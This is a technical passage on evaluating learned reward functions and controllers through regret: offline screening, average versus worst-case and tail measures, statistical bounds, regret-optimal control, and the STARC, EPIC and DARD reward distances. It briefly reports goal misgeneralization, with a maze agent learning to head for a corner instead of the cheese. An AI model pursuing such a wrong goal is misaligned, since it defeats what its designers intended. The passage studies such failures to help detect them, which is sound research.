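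The first agent's success is therefore evidence about the whole training process, including the order in which the reward changed. Retraining with a new agent tests the finished reward function on its own. McKinney and colleagues found that the severity of the failures depended on the design of the reward model and on which trajectories were in its data, and called for more tests of this kind. Retraining takes much more computation than calculating accuracy on stored comparisons, but it covers the states a new agent will pass through while it is still bad at the task.

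### When an offline score is good enough for screening

An offline score can be less accurate when an engineer will test several finalists in closed loop than when they will deploy the top candidate untested, because it only has to keep a good candidate on the shortlist. Shortlist regret is the value of the best candidate overall minus the value of the best one on the shortlist. Among the eight driving planners, shortlisting only the one with the highest NAVSIM score gives a regret of 6.1 points. Shortlisting the top two gives zero regret, because they include SparseDriveV2, the best planner in closed loop, and requires closed-loop tests of only two planners instead of eight.

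This calculation requires closed-loop results for an earlier set of candidates, including some that the score ranked low. Those candidates should resemble the new ones in design and task, since a metric that worked for motorway driving gave the worst handover model the best score. They should also be about as good as the new ones, because the benchmark for reward models could help remove the weakest candidates before reinforcement learning but could not rank the decent ones. If regret in the earlier results was low only when the shortlist was long, the engineer has to test a long shortlist.

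An offline score can stop predicting closed-loop regret once developers tune their systems to it. A simple safeguard is to add a few randomly chosen candidates from outside the shortlist to each round of closed-loop tests. If they regularly do as well as the shortlisted ones, the score is no longer useful for shortlisting.

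## Average and worst-case regret

A controller's regret may be zero on an open road and large at a difficult merge. To report one figure, engineers have to average the regret over situations or take the largest value, and decide what counts as a situation. Three things can vary: the scenario s, which includes the starting state; the disturbance w, an outside influence such as a series of gusts during the run; and the true objective R, if people's answers fit more than one objective.

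| What varies | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario s | Σ p(s) r(π; s) | max r(π; s) over a stated set of scenarios |
| Disturbance w | Σ p(w) r(π; w) | max r(π; w) / ‖w‖² over all nonzero w |
| True objective R | Σ q(R) r(π; R) | max r(π; R) over all R that fit the data |

Here r is the regret of controller π, p is how often a scenario or disturbance occurs, and q(R) is the probability of objective R given the answers. The energy of a disturbance, ‖w‖², is the sum of its squared values over the run. Without dividing by this energy, the worst case would usually be infinite, because a stronger gust causes a larger loss. Many studies vary only one of the scenario, disturbance and objective. For example, Krupa and colleagues averaged over 200 starting states, with no disturbances and one hidden objective.

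### The mean, the maximum and the tail

Suppose that two controllers drive in five equally common scenarios and have these regrets:

| Controller | Open road | Rain | Roadworks | Merge | Blocked lane | Mean | Mean of worst two | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 4.5 | 8 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

A is better by the mean and B by the maximum. The mean of the worst two is a tail average, or conditional value at risk (CVaR). For a loss X and a level α, *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives the standard formula:

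CVaR_α(X) = minimum over t of { t + average of max(X − t, 0) / (1 − α) }

When α is 0.6, this measure is the average regret over the worst 40 per cent of scenarios. For controller A, the best t is 1. Only the regret in the blocked-lane scenario exceeds t, by 7 points, so the average excess over the five scenarios is 1.4 and the measure is 1 + 1.4/0.4 = 4.5. The measure equals the mean regret when α is 0 and approaches the maximum as α approaches 1. A and B tie when the tail contains the worst three scenarios, so which controller looks better depends on α.

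*How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (2026) shows that a tail average also depends on which sources of chance engineers pool. Suppose half of all training runs produce a controller with a regret of 1 in every scenario, and the other half produce one with a regret of 3. The mean regret is 2 whether or not engineers pool the results. With α at 0.5, the tail averages of the two controllers are 1 and 3, which average 2, but the worst half of the pooled results averages 3.

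### Averaging ratios or dividing averages

To average normalised regret across scenarios, engineers can divide each scenario's regret by its best-to-worst range and then average the results, or they can divide the average regret by the average range.

| | Regret of A | Regret of B | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Motorway merge | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Average of the ratios | 27.5% | 15% | |
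| Ratio of the averages | 5.4% | 19.9% | |

B is better by the first method, which averages the ratios, because parking and merging count equally even though much less is at stake in parking. The second method always ranks controllers in the same order as their mean regret, so it is the better choice if one point means the same in every scenario. If people have compared only trajectories from the same starting state, their answers don't establish that points are comparable across scenarios, and averaging the ratios is a defensible convention.

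### What a finite test shows

If regret has a standard deviation of σ, the mean regret over n independent runs has a standard error of σ/√n. With σ equal to 2 points, 100 runs give a standard error of 0.2 points, and 400 runs give 0.1.

Starting the controller and its comparator from the same states reduces the error, because a difficult state raises both costs and much of the variation cancels. The variance of the estimated mean regret is

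(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) / n

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two costs and ρ is their correlation. If both standard deviations are 10 and ρ is 0.95, 100 paired runs give a standard error of 0.32. With unpaired runs it is 1.41, and matching the paired result would take 2,000 runs of each controller. Pairing matters a great deal in the experiment with the three masses, where the comparator's costs ranged from 0.05 to 4.4 and the best learned cost had an average regret of 0.013. If the costs had a standard deviation of about 1, unpaired runs from 200 states would have a standard error of 0.1, far too large to detect that regret.

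These formulas assume independent runs. *LEAF* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that control robots, has 40 tasks with three versions each, which gives 120 paired results for any two models. A model that fails one version of a task is more likely to fail the others, so the benchmark's statistical tests keep the three versions together. If the differences between two models had a correlation of 0.5 within each task, the 120 results would be only as informative as 60 independent ones. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that shared equipment or operators can also make robot trials correlated.

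Rare severe losses need a different calculation. If such a loss occurs with frequency p, the probability of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the frequency is the p that makes this probability 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*Physical AI* gives upper bounds on the probability of a severe loss: 13.9 per cent after 20 runs without one, and 5.8 per cent after 50. After 300 such runs, the bound is 1 per cent. One severe loss in 300 runs would raise it to 1.6 per cent, by the exact method that *CORE-RL* (2026) uses to certify controllers with any number of failures.

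A severe-loss frequency of 1 per cent may still be far too high. If each severe loss adds 1,000 points of regret to its run, that frequency raises the average regret by 10 points. Even if the true frequency is 0.5 per cent, 300 runs have a 22 per cent chance of containing no severe loss, and the measured average would then be 5 points too low. Reducing the upper bound on the frequency to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 runs without a severe loss.

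Testing many controllers and keeping the best weakens any such guarantee. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) considers several policies, each with its own random runs and bound. If each bound holds with 95 per cent probability, the probability that the bounds for 20 policies all hold is only 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. The guarantee for the policy with the lowest bound can be just as weak. Engineers can compensate by calculating each bound at 99.75 per cent confidence, which keeps the probability that all 20 hold at 95 per cent or more, even if the policies share starting states.

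The largest regret in a sample is only a lower bound on the true maximum, because the runs may have missed a worse scenario. After 300 runs, we can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 1 per cent of future runs from the same distribution will have a regret above the largest one observed, by the same argument as for severe losses. The observed maximum may also be too low because the search for a comparator missed a better plan.

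### Searching for the worst case

Engineers can start from a bad scenario and keep changing it in ways that increase the regret, instead of drawing scenarios at random. The maximum regret is at least as high as the regret in any scenario found this way. If the search finds no scenario with high regret, the maximum may still be high, because the search may have got stuck at a local maximum.

Optimisation can replace sampling if a formula gives the regret for each scenario and a solver can find the formula's global maximum. Linear programs, which have a linear objective and linear constraints, meet this condition, as do some problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. If there are only a few scenarios, engineers can test them all. Neither approach is usually available for a neural network driving in a detailed simulator, so search gives only a lower bound on the worst-case regret.

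### Worst cases over what people might want

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that without a way to learn the true reward, every policy has a worst-case regret over objectives of at least half the attainable value. This is because reversing a reward function swaps its best and worst policies. A policy that loses 30 per cent of the range between best and worst under R loses 70 per cent under −R, so its loss is at least half under one of the two. A single reliable comparison can rule out R or −R.

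This suggests asking the questions that reduce the worst case fastest. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, represent a user's preference as a weighted sum of features and look for two plausible sets of weights with very different consequences. If P is the best path under weights w_P, and Q is the best under w_Q, the regret of P under w_Q is a ratio of costs:

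r(w_P, w_Q) = cost of P under w_Q / cost of Q under w_Q

The method scores each pair of paths by adding r(w_P, w_Q) and r(w_Q, w_P) and multiplying the sum by the probabilities of both sets of weights. It then asks the user to compare the two paths in the highest-scoring pair.

In the delivery van's earlier choice, route A took 20 minutes with 10 jolts and route B took 26 minutes with 2 jolts. Suppose a jolt might be as bad as 0.5 or 1.5 extra minutes. At 0.5, A is equivalent to 25 minutes and B to 27, a ratio of 1.08. At 1.5, A is equivalent to 35 minutes and B to 29, a ratio of 1.21. The two ratios add up to 2.29. If two weights lead to the same route, their ratios add up to exactly 2, the lowest possible sum, so the method avoids asking about differences that wouldn't change the van's behaviour. If the user prefers B, that rules out all weights below 0.75.

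Finding the exact best question means solving a non-convex problem, which is generally hard. Wilde and colleagues therefore drew 200 random sets of weights for their driving tasks and searched the 40,000 ordered pairs. Their maximum is taken over a sample, so it has the weakness described above.

They compared the method with one that asks the question expected to reveal the most about the weights. They scored each result by its path error, which is the ratio of the learned path's cost to the best path's cost, minus 1. They adapted this ratio for the driving tasks, where the objective was a reward. In each test, a simulated user answered ten questions.

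In a driving task with four features, the two methods ended with similar path errors, although the maximum-regret method had the larger error in the weights. In a version with more features, the maximum-regret method's mean and median path errors were close to zero after eight questions, while the other method's median was still about 0.05 after ten. In a navigation task with 19 weights, the maximum-regret method found the best path in nearly all trials after five questions, but neither method learned the weights well. The maximum-regret method also asked easier questions in the four-feature task, because two paths with very different costs are easier to tell apart. The simulated user answered them correctly with an average probability of 94 per cent, against 84 per cent for the other method.

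Wilde and colleagues also tested whether a low error in one scenario predicts a low error in others. In the first driving task, path error in training correlated at 0.92 with path error in new scenarios, and weight error correlated at 0.28. In the navigation task neither was predictive, because each weight concerned one area of the map and a new route crossed different areas. All of these results come from simulated users who follow the assumed model, so the study does not establish that real people would find the questions easy.

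Engineers can also choose a controller cautiously when several objectives remain plausible. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a policy that limits its tail risk, relative to a human demonstrator, over the plausible reward functions. The policy is trained to imitate the demonstrator where the data leave the reward uncertain, and to outperform the demonstrator where the data clearly show which states are good or bad.

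### A worst case by linear programming

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, calculated a maximum exactly. They simulated a rule that chooses one of five candidates to receive something scarce, such as a kidney. Each candidate has five features between 0 and 1, and the rule picks the candidate with the highest weighted sum. The true weights ω* and the learned weights ω̂ are never negative, and each set sums to 1.

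Average regret was mean regret divided by mean range over 300 random decisions, the second of the two methods above. The 300 decisions were the same for every learned rule, so the results are paired. Worst-case regret was the largest possible regret in any decision divided by the largest possible range, which is 1 here.

The largest regret is the solution of a linear program. Let d be the features of the truly best candidate minus those of the chosen one. Then

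maximise ω*·d, subject to ω̂·d ≤ 0 and −1 ≤ dⱼ ≤ 1 for every feature j

The objective is the regret, and the first constraint requires the learned rule to score the chosen candidate at least as highly as the best one. With two features, true weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and learned weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the solution is d = (1, −2/3). This is the difference between a candidate with features (1, 0) and one with features (0, 2/3). The learned rule scores both at 0.4, so a tiny change can make it choose the second. The second's true score is 0.27 and the first's is 0.6, so the worst-case regret is 0.33.

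Flanigan and Si also prove that if the absolute errors in the weights sum to ε, the regret is at most 2ε. In this example ε is 0.4, so the bound is 0.8. The linear program implies a tighter bound of ε, or 0.4. Since ω̂·d is at most zero, the regret ω*·d is at most (ω* − ω̂)·d, which is at most ε because every entry of d has absolute value at most 1.

The experiment tested what happens when people cannot decide but have to answer anyway. The learner assumed ordinary logistic answers, while the simulated people resolved their indecision in one of three ways. The results are averages over 40 random sets of true weights.

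| How people answer when undecided | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Use the most important feature that settles the question | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The first two rows swap places when regret is measured by the worst case instead of the average. Flanigan and Si explain that people who rely on one important feature cause the learner to overweight it, so even the learner's mistakes tend to favour candidates who are strong on that feature. Coin flips cause errors in no particular direction, and in some decisions those errors do more damage.

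The worst cases are 15 to 42 times the averages partly because the linear program may choose any two candidates, however unusual. Few of the random decisions would contain a pair as extreme as the one in the example. Each worst-case figure is the maximum over decisions, averaged over 40 objectives, so the worst case for at least one objective must have equalled or exceeded the figure shown. The decisions were separate and did not affect later candidates, whereas a similar calculation for a closed-loop controller would have to cover whole trajectories.

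Letting people report indecision reduced regret. In one setting with frequent indecision, the average regret after 25 questions was 0.03 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent for a learner that received ideal forced answers. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, but real people might use the option to avoid difficult questions.

### Regret-optimal control

Worst cases are also a basis for designing controllers. H-infinity control, a standard method for systems with unpredictable disturbances, minimises the largest cost per unit of disturbance energy:

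max over w of cost(π, w) / ‖w‖²

Goel and Hassibi (2020), in *Regret-optimal control in dynamic environments*, subtract the cost of the best actions in hindsight:

max over w of [cost(π, w) − lowest possible cost given w] / ‖w‖²

The comparator is clairvoyant, meaning it is given every future gust in advance. If γ² is the smallest achievable value of the maximum ratio of regret to ‖w‖², a controller that achieves it has regret of at most γ²‖w‖² for any disturbance w.

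The two methods can favour different controllers. Suppose that a drone might meet either of two disturbances, each with an energy of 1:

| Disturbance | Clairvoyant cost | Cost of X | Cost of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady headwind | 90 | 100 | 105 |
| Alternating gusts | 10 | 60 | 20 |

X has the lower worst-case cost, 100 against 105, but Y has the lower worst-case regret, 15 against 50. The headwind leads to a high cost for any controller, whereas X's cost in the gusts is 50 above the comparator's. Subtracting the comparator's cost can change which controller has the lower maximum, because that cost differs between disturbances, but it can't change which has the lower average.

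Goel and Hassibi calculate the regret-optimal controller by converting the problem into an H-infinity problem for a system with twice as many state variables. They tested the controller on a simulated inverted pendulum. With independent random noise, its cost was between that of H-infinity control and that of the average-cost controller, which minimises average cost for such noise. When the average disturbance switched between 1 and −1 every 15 steps, the regret-optimal controller did much better than the average-cost controller and about as well as H-infinity control. *Regret-Optimal Control for Finite-State Systems* (Polatov and Sabag, 2026) reports similar intermediate behaviour in systems with a finite number of states, and some cases where the regret-optimal policy beat both alternatives.

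Y's higher cost in the headwind illustrates a drawback of minimising worst-case regret. *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets* (2025) considers a set of possible disturbance distributions and notes that this approach can give more balanced performance across the set, but perhaps a higher worst-case expected cost. Regret can also be measured without a clairvoyant comparator, and *Regret-Optimal Linear-Quadratic Control under Distributional Drift* (2026) instead uses the best policy that has no knowledge of future disturbances.

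The method of Goel and Hassibi requires known dynamics. Martin, Furieri and colleagues (2023), in *Regret Optimal Control for Uncertain Stochastic Systems*, combine exact optimisation with sampling to relax this requirement. They draw N random versions of the dynamics, calculate the worst disturbance for each version exactly, and choose the controller with the smallest maximum over all N. That maximum is an optimistic estimate, since unsampled dynamics may be worse. But if

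N ≥ (2/ε)(δ + ln(1/β))

then with a probability of at least 1 − β, the regret limit holds for all but a fraction ε of possible dynamics. Here δ is the number of variables in the optimisation.

In an example of a mass on a spring, a fully flexible controller has 381 variables, and the formula requires about 15,300 samples to cover 95 per cent of dynamics with 90 per cent confidence. Making the controller follow the same rule at every step reduces this to 39 variables and about 1,650 samples, and raised the regret limit by at most 9 per cent. A controller fixed in advance would need only 45 samples, because it is not tuned on the same dynamics used to certify it.

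Martin and colleagues then compared the controller with an H-infinity design under several kinds of disturbance. The regret-based controller usually had the lower cost, often even under the worst disturbance for the dynamics being tested. The H-infinity design minimises the cost of the worst combination of disturbance and dynamics, so it isn't guaranteed to perform well under other dynamics.

Like the earlier limits on MPC's loss, these guarantees apply only to the cost that the designers supply, which may be learned.

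### When to use which

The strongest argument for the average comes from the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions described earlier. If J is a true utility function and the test scenarios occur as often as they do in real use, preferences between lotteries depend only on average utility. The average already gives a terrible outcome the right weight, because the utility of that outcome is very low. Averages therefore suit frequent, recoverable losses, such as a few wasted minutes per delivery, where good and bad days offset each other and the data contain enough of both.

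Irreversible losses weaken each part of this argument. They are usually too rare for a test to measure how often they happen. People may never have compared trajectories that include them, so a learned objective may misjudge how bad they are. Simulations also tend to reset after every run. A car with a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrecked on each drive has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 drives, but an average over separate runs leaves out the value of the drives a wrecked car will never make.

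Average regret can also be low when an agent has learned the wrong goal. In one task from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), an agent has to find cheese that is nearly always in the corner of a maze. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1 per cent of mazes and an agent loses 1 point for missing it, an agent that always heads for the corner has an average regret of 0.01 and a maximum regret of 1. At this frequency, agents trained on randomly drawn mazes learned to pursue the corner, while those trained on mazes that an adversary selected for high regret learned to pursue the cheese.

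One implausible scenario can determine the maximum regret. Suppose a child runs out a metre in front of a moving car. Any controller that cannot foresee this will hit the child, so regret against the best such controller may be zero. A clairvoyant controller would have braked earlier, so every real controller has very large regret against it, and minimising the maximum of this regret would mean driving everywhere at walking pace. A worst-case figure therefore needs a stated limit on the scenarios, such as a maximum disturbance energy or a minimum warning distance.

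Tail averages are a compromise between the average and the worst case, since they give extra weight to bad cases without depending on a single one. *Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization* (2024) also protects against errors in the estimated frequencies of cases. It minimises the tail average of regret under the worst distribution within a certain distance of the estimated one.

Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Adversaries*, used a tail average of regret to train a driving planner. A neural network that normally predicts traffic learned to make one or two nearby cars behave as attackers. Regret is the planner's loss relative to that of a frozen copy of the original planner facing the same attack, so a scene that is hard for both adds little. The tail average covers only two cases per scene, an attack by one car and an attack by two. The table gives closed-loop nuPlan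 scores, where higher is better.

| Training objective | Hard scenarios | Random scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None (original planner) | 77.45 | 90.04 |
| Average regret | 76.80 | 90.60 |
| Tail average of regret | 80.05 | 90.71 |
| Tail average, with no protection for normal driving | 80.20 | 88.60 |

Training on the average did not improve results on the hard scenarios, while training on the tail improved them by 2.6 points, a large gain compared with the standard deviation of 0.4 points between three training runs. The last row shows that training on bad cases alone made the planner worse at ordinary driving. Nie and colleagues also found that more aggressive searches for attacks caused more disruption but made the other cars move less realistically. They point out that their attacks do not cover every dangerous scenario, so even the planner trained on the tail has no formal safety guarantee.

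## Bounding regret by the distance between objectives

Most of the regret figures so far required building and running a controller. When the true objective is known, as in a benchmark, engineers can instead compare it with the learned one before training a controller. A direct comparison separates errors in the learned objective from failures of the optimiser, and it can cover situations that one controller never encounters.

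Subtracting one reward function from the other does not work as a measure of distance, because rescaling or shifting a reward function can change the result without changing which options the controller prefers. For the delivery van, the square root of the summed squared differences between objective P and the true values is 3. Multiplying all of P's scores by 10 raises this distance to about 109, and adding 100 to each score instead raises it to about 173, but the van behaves the same way in both cases.

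### How STARC compares two objectives

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that avoid this problem. The calculation has three steps:

1. Remove from each reward function the parts that affect no ranking of policies.
2. Divide each result by its norm, so that the unit no longer matters.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

For a single choice, such as the van's route, the only irrelevant parts of an objective are its unit and any added constant. Subtracting the mean removes the constant. The table uses the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, for the last two steps.

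| Objective | River, ring, town | Mean subtracted | Divided by the norm | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 10, 7, 2 | 3.67, 0.67, −4.33 | 0.64, 0.12, −0.76 | 0 |
| P | 8, 9, 1 | 2, 3, −5 | 0.32, 0.49, −0.81 | 0.49 |
| Q | 9, 1, 3 | 4.67, −3.33, −1.33 | 0.79, −0.57, −0.23 | 0.88 |

This distance is 0 for objectives that rank all lotteries alike and 2 for objectives that rank them in exactly the opposite order. Multiplying P by 10 or adding 100 to it no longer changes the distance.

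Q is further from the true objective than P, yet the van has no regret with Q and a regret of 3 with P. This can happen because STARC reflects the worst choice that the learned objective could favour, which need not be its top choice. Q gives the town centre the same score as a lottery with a 25 per cent chance of the river road and a 75 per cent chance of the ring road. The lottery's true value is 7.75 and the town centre's is 2, so preferring the town centre would lose 5.75 points, or 72 per cent of the range. The largest such loss under P is 45 per cent of the range. If a flood closed the river road, the van would make a bad choice with Q and the right one with P.

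In a task with many steps, shaping and redistribution also leave the ranking of policies unchanged, so the first step has to remove them too. Skalse and colleagues give a simple method. Choose any fixed policy, such as one that acts at random, and let V(s) be its value from state s under the reward function R. Then replace R with

c(s, a) = average over s′ of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s)

The result is the gain from taking action a once and then following the fixed policy, compared with following that policy from the start. Averaging over next states removes the effect of redistributing reward among them. Shaping with a potential Φ cancels because it adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward and lowers V(s) by Φ(s) in every state. Another method searches for the equivalent reward function with the smallest norm. It bounds regret more tightly, but Skalse and colleagues found that it required too much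 computation for their experiments.

### EPIC and its impossible transitions

EPIC, the earlier method of Gleave and colleagues, also removes shaping and scale. It replaces each reward with

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The average covers random actions A and random states S and S′. The term R(s, A, S′) is the average reward for leaving s, so subtracting it cancels a potential at s. The term γR(s′, A, S′) cancels the potential at s′, and the last term cancels a constant. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two converted reward functions over a sample of transitions. The distance lies between 0 and 1.

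EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so the average includes transitions that cannot happen, such as a robot jumping across a room. The result therefore doesn't depend on the dynamics, which is useful if the dynamics may change. But a reward function learned from data was never trained on such jumps, so its values for them are arbitrary.

Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret of perfect optimisation is at most

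16K‖R‖₂ × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

where K is the largest factor by which either optimal policy visits a transition more often than the sample does. With a uniform sample, K is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions. For 100 states and four actions that is 40,000, so with γ at 0.9 the limit could be 6.4 million times the norm times the distance. The formula shows that regret disappears as the distance approaches zero, but it seldom gives a useful number.

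The sample of transitions matters in practice too. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function, Mirage, for a simulated maze. It equals the true reward except near a false goal behind a wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the real goal. On transitions from random movement, Mirage had an EPIC distance of 0.017, because random movement rarely reached the false goal. A reward model that trained a good agent had a distance of 0.036 on the same data, so Mirage looked better. On a mixture of random and expert movement, Mirage's distance was 0.397. The agent trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for an agent trained on the true reward.

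EPIC did detect another failure in the same maze. The original agents trained with two reward functions learned from demonstrations did well, with average returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but new agents trained on the finished functions earned only −27.3 and −30.7. The two functions' EPIC distances, 0.57 and 0.78 on random movement, were more than ten times that of the good reward model.

### DARD's use of the dynamics

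In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) tried to keep the comparison close to transitions that can happen. Their distance, DARD, uses the same kind of correction as EPIC but draws the next states from a model of the environment. They tested it on Reacher, a simulated robot arm that has to touch a target, with one reward model trained on numerical rewards and another on comparisons. The distances in the table use transitions from random actions.

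| Reward model learned from | EPIC distance | DARD distance | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical rewards | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

EPIC ranks the two models in the wrong order and DARD ranks them in the right one. The size of the DARD distance is less informative. In another task, avoiding bouncing balls, the model learned from comparisons had a larger distance, 0.110, but its agent's return was only 10 per cent lower than that of the agent trained on numerical rewards. The agent trained on the true reward had the lowest return, although the true reward's distance is zero by definition. The learned models were fitted to a shaped version of the reward, which was probably easier to optimise.

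DARD works poorly when all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, as when a robot moves a tiny distance at each step and its reward changes smoothly. Noise in the learned reward can then outweigh the real differences.

Neither EPIC nor DARD removes differences caused by redistribution. Suppose a reward function gives reward only for one action in one state, with 1 point if the system stays there and 0.1 if it moves. Swapping the two numbers never changes the ranking of policies, because each policy's value is still proportional to how often it takes that action. EPIC nevertheless gives the two versions a positive distance.

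DARD also doesn't fully exclude impossible transitions. Its last correction term pairs a state that can follow s with a state that can follow s′, and the system may be unable to move from the first to the second. Skalse and colleagues give an example with three states in a fixed cycle, where actions have no effect. In this example, two reward functions that differ only on impossible transitions have a positive DARD distance, although all policies perform equally well under each.

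### Soundness and completeness

Write J for true value, Ĵ for value under the learned objective, and d for the distance between the two reward functions. Skalse and colleagues call a distance sound if there is a positive constant U such that, for any two reward functions and any policies π₁ and π₂ with Ĵ(π₂) ≥ Ĵ(π₁),

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × (max J − min J) × d

Switching to a policy that scores at least as high on the learned objective can lower the true objective by at most a certain share of its range, and that share is proportional to the distance between the two objectives.

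A distance is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for any two reward functions, some pair of policies with Ĵ(π₂) ≥ Ĵ(π₁) has

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≥ L × (max J − min J) × d

A large distance then means that a large loss is possible for at least one pair of policies. The definition also requires a distance of zero when neither reward function distinguishes between any policies.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is both sound and complete, and that any other distance with both properties equals STARC up to a factor bounded between two positive constants. EPIC has neither property. It is unsound because two reward functions can disagree completely about everything the controller can do but share a very large term on impossible transitions. That term dominates the correlation, so the EPIC distance approaches zero even though the controller could still lose the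 full range of achievable return.

The two theorems cover only the loss caused by the objective. The upper limit applies to regret against the true optimum only if the controller scores at least as well as that optimum under the learned objective. A controller may fall short of that score if its solver stopped early or its dynamics model was wrong. If the controller starts from a known policy and improves its learned score, soundness still limits how much true value it can lose compared with that policy, even if the optimisation is incomplete.

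The proofs also assume a finite number of states and actions. Engineers can calculate STARC distances for a robot with continuous movements, but the guarantee does not formally apply in that case. The constants U and L depend on the environment, which makes it hard to convert a distance into a regret value.

### A disk, a square and a rectangle

A two-dimensional example shows how much the environment matters. Suppose we represent each policy by a point (x, y), where x is its total progress and y its total smoothness, and the true value is x + 0.1y. The true reward is the vector (1, 0.1), and a policy's value depends on how far its point lies in that direction. Let the learned reward be (1, −0.1), which wrongly penalises smoothness. The angle t between the two vectors is 11.4 degrees, and their STARC distance is 2 sin(t/2), or 0.20.

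If the achievable points form a disk of radius 1, the best policy for each reward is the point on the edge in that reward's direction. The true value of the learned optimum is cos t times that of the true optimum, and the worst policy lies on the opposite edge. The range-normalised regret is therefore

(1 − cos t) / 2

which is 0.01 at 11.4 degrees. The worst pair of policies is different. Two points at opposite ends of a line at right angles to the learned reward have equal learned scores, and the true loss from choosing the wrong one is sin t of the range, or 0.20.

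The achievable points now form a square with corners at (±1, ±1). The true optimum is the corner (1, 1), with a true value of 1.1, and the learned optimum is (1, −1), with a true value of 0.9. The range of true values is 2.2, so the regret is 0.2/2.2, or about 0.09. The table adds another learned reward and a rectangle ten times as tall as the square.

| Achievable points | Learned reward | Angle | Regret of the learned optimum | Loss for the worst pair |
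|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | (1, −0.1) | 11.4° | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Square | (1, −0.1) | 11.4° | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Square | (1, 0.308) | 11.4° | 0 | 0.19 |
| Tall rectangle | (1, −0.1) | 11.4° | 0.50 | 1.00 |

On the disk, turning the reward slightly moves the optimum slightly along the edge. The true value is almost flat there, so the regret grows only with the square of the angle, as it did for small errors in the quadratic cost. On the square, the optimum stays at one corner until the reward turns far enough, then jumps to another. The learned rewards (1, −0.1) and (1, 0.308) are at the same angle from the true reward, on opposite sides, but only the first causes a jump.

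Completeness concerns the worst pair, so the learned optimum can have no regret even at a distance of 0.20. For the disk, U can be 1 and L 0.5, so the worst loss is always between half the distance and all of it. For the tall rectangle, the same distance allows a loss of the whole range, so U has to be at least 5. The learned reward is wrong about smoothness, and policies in the rectangle differ ten times as much in smoothness.

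Skalse and colleagues explain that when states and actions are finite, the occupancy measures of all policies form a many-dimensional shape with flat faces and corners. Jumps like those on the square are therefore normal, although a shape with very many corners can behave almost like a disk.

### How well the distances track regret

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 measures on small random environments with 32 states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.95. For each of 49,152 pairs of reward functions, they calculated the range-normalised regret of optimising one instead of the other and averaged it over both directions. The table shows how strongly some of the measures correlated with that regret. The L1 norm is the sum of absolute values, and the weighted version counts each transition in proportion to its probability.

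| What the first step removes | Norm for scaling | Norm for distance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No scaling | L2 | 0.304 |
| Nothing | L2 | L2 | 0.618 |
| Shaping, by EPIC's method | L2 | L2 | 0.778 |
| Shaping, by DARD's method | L2 | L2 | 0.782 |
| Shaping and redistribution (STARC) | L2 | L2 | 0.856 |
| Shaping, by DARD's method | L1 | Weighted L1 | 0.861 |
| Shaping and redistribution (STARC) | L1 | L1 | 0.873 |
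| Shaping, using a value function | L1 | Weighted L1 | 0.876 |

Plain subtraction, in the first row, did worst of these. STARC clearly beat EPIC and DARD when all three used the L2 norm, but much of its lead over DARD disappeared when each used its best norm. The measure with the highest correlation does not remove redistribution, so it is not a STARC distance. Skalse and colleagues suggest that weighting has a similar effect, because it ignores impossible transitions. STARC was the more dependable choice, since its correlation never fell below 0.70 as long as the rewards were scaled, while the correlation for EPIC's method fell to 0.05 with one combination of norms.

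Even an exact STARC distance would not correlate perfectly with regret in this test, because the researchers measured only the regret of optimal policies and the theorems concern the worst pair. The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, because for each of 192 environments the researchers drew 16 pairs of random reward functions and compared the first function in each pair with 16 points on the line towards the second. None of the reward functions was learned from people, so the correlations may not apply to the errors real reward models make.

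Distances are harder to estimate in larger environments. Skalse and colleagues used a neural network to estimate V for the Reacher arm and compared the true reward with four others:

| Compared reward | Exact distance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| True reward with shaping added | 0 | 0.90 |
| True reward with a second, less important target | Not reported | 1.26 |
| Random reward | About 1.41 | 1.38 |
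| Negative of the true reward | 2 | 1.71 |

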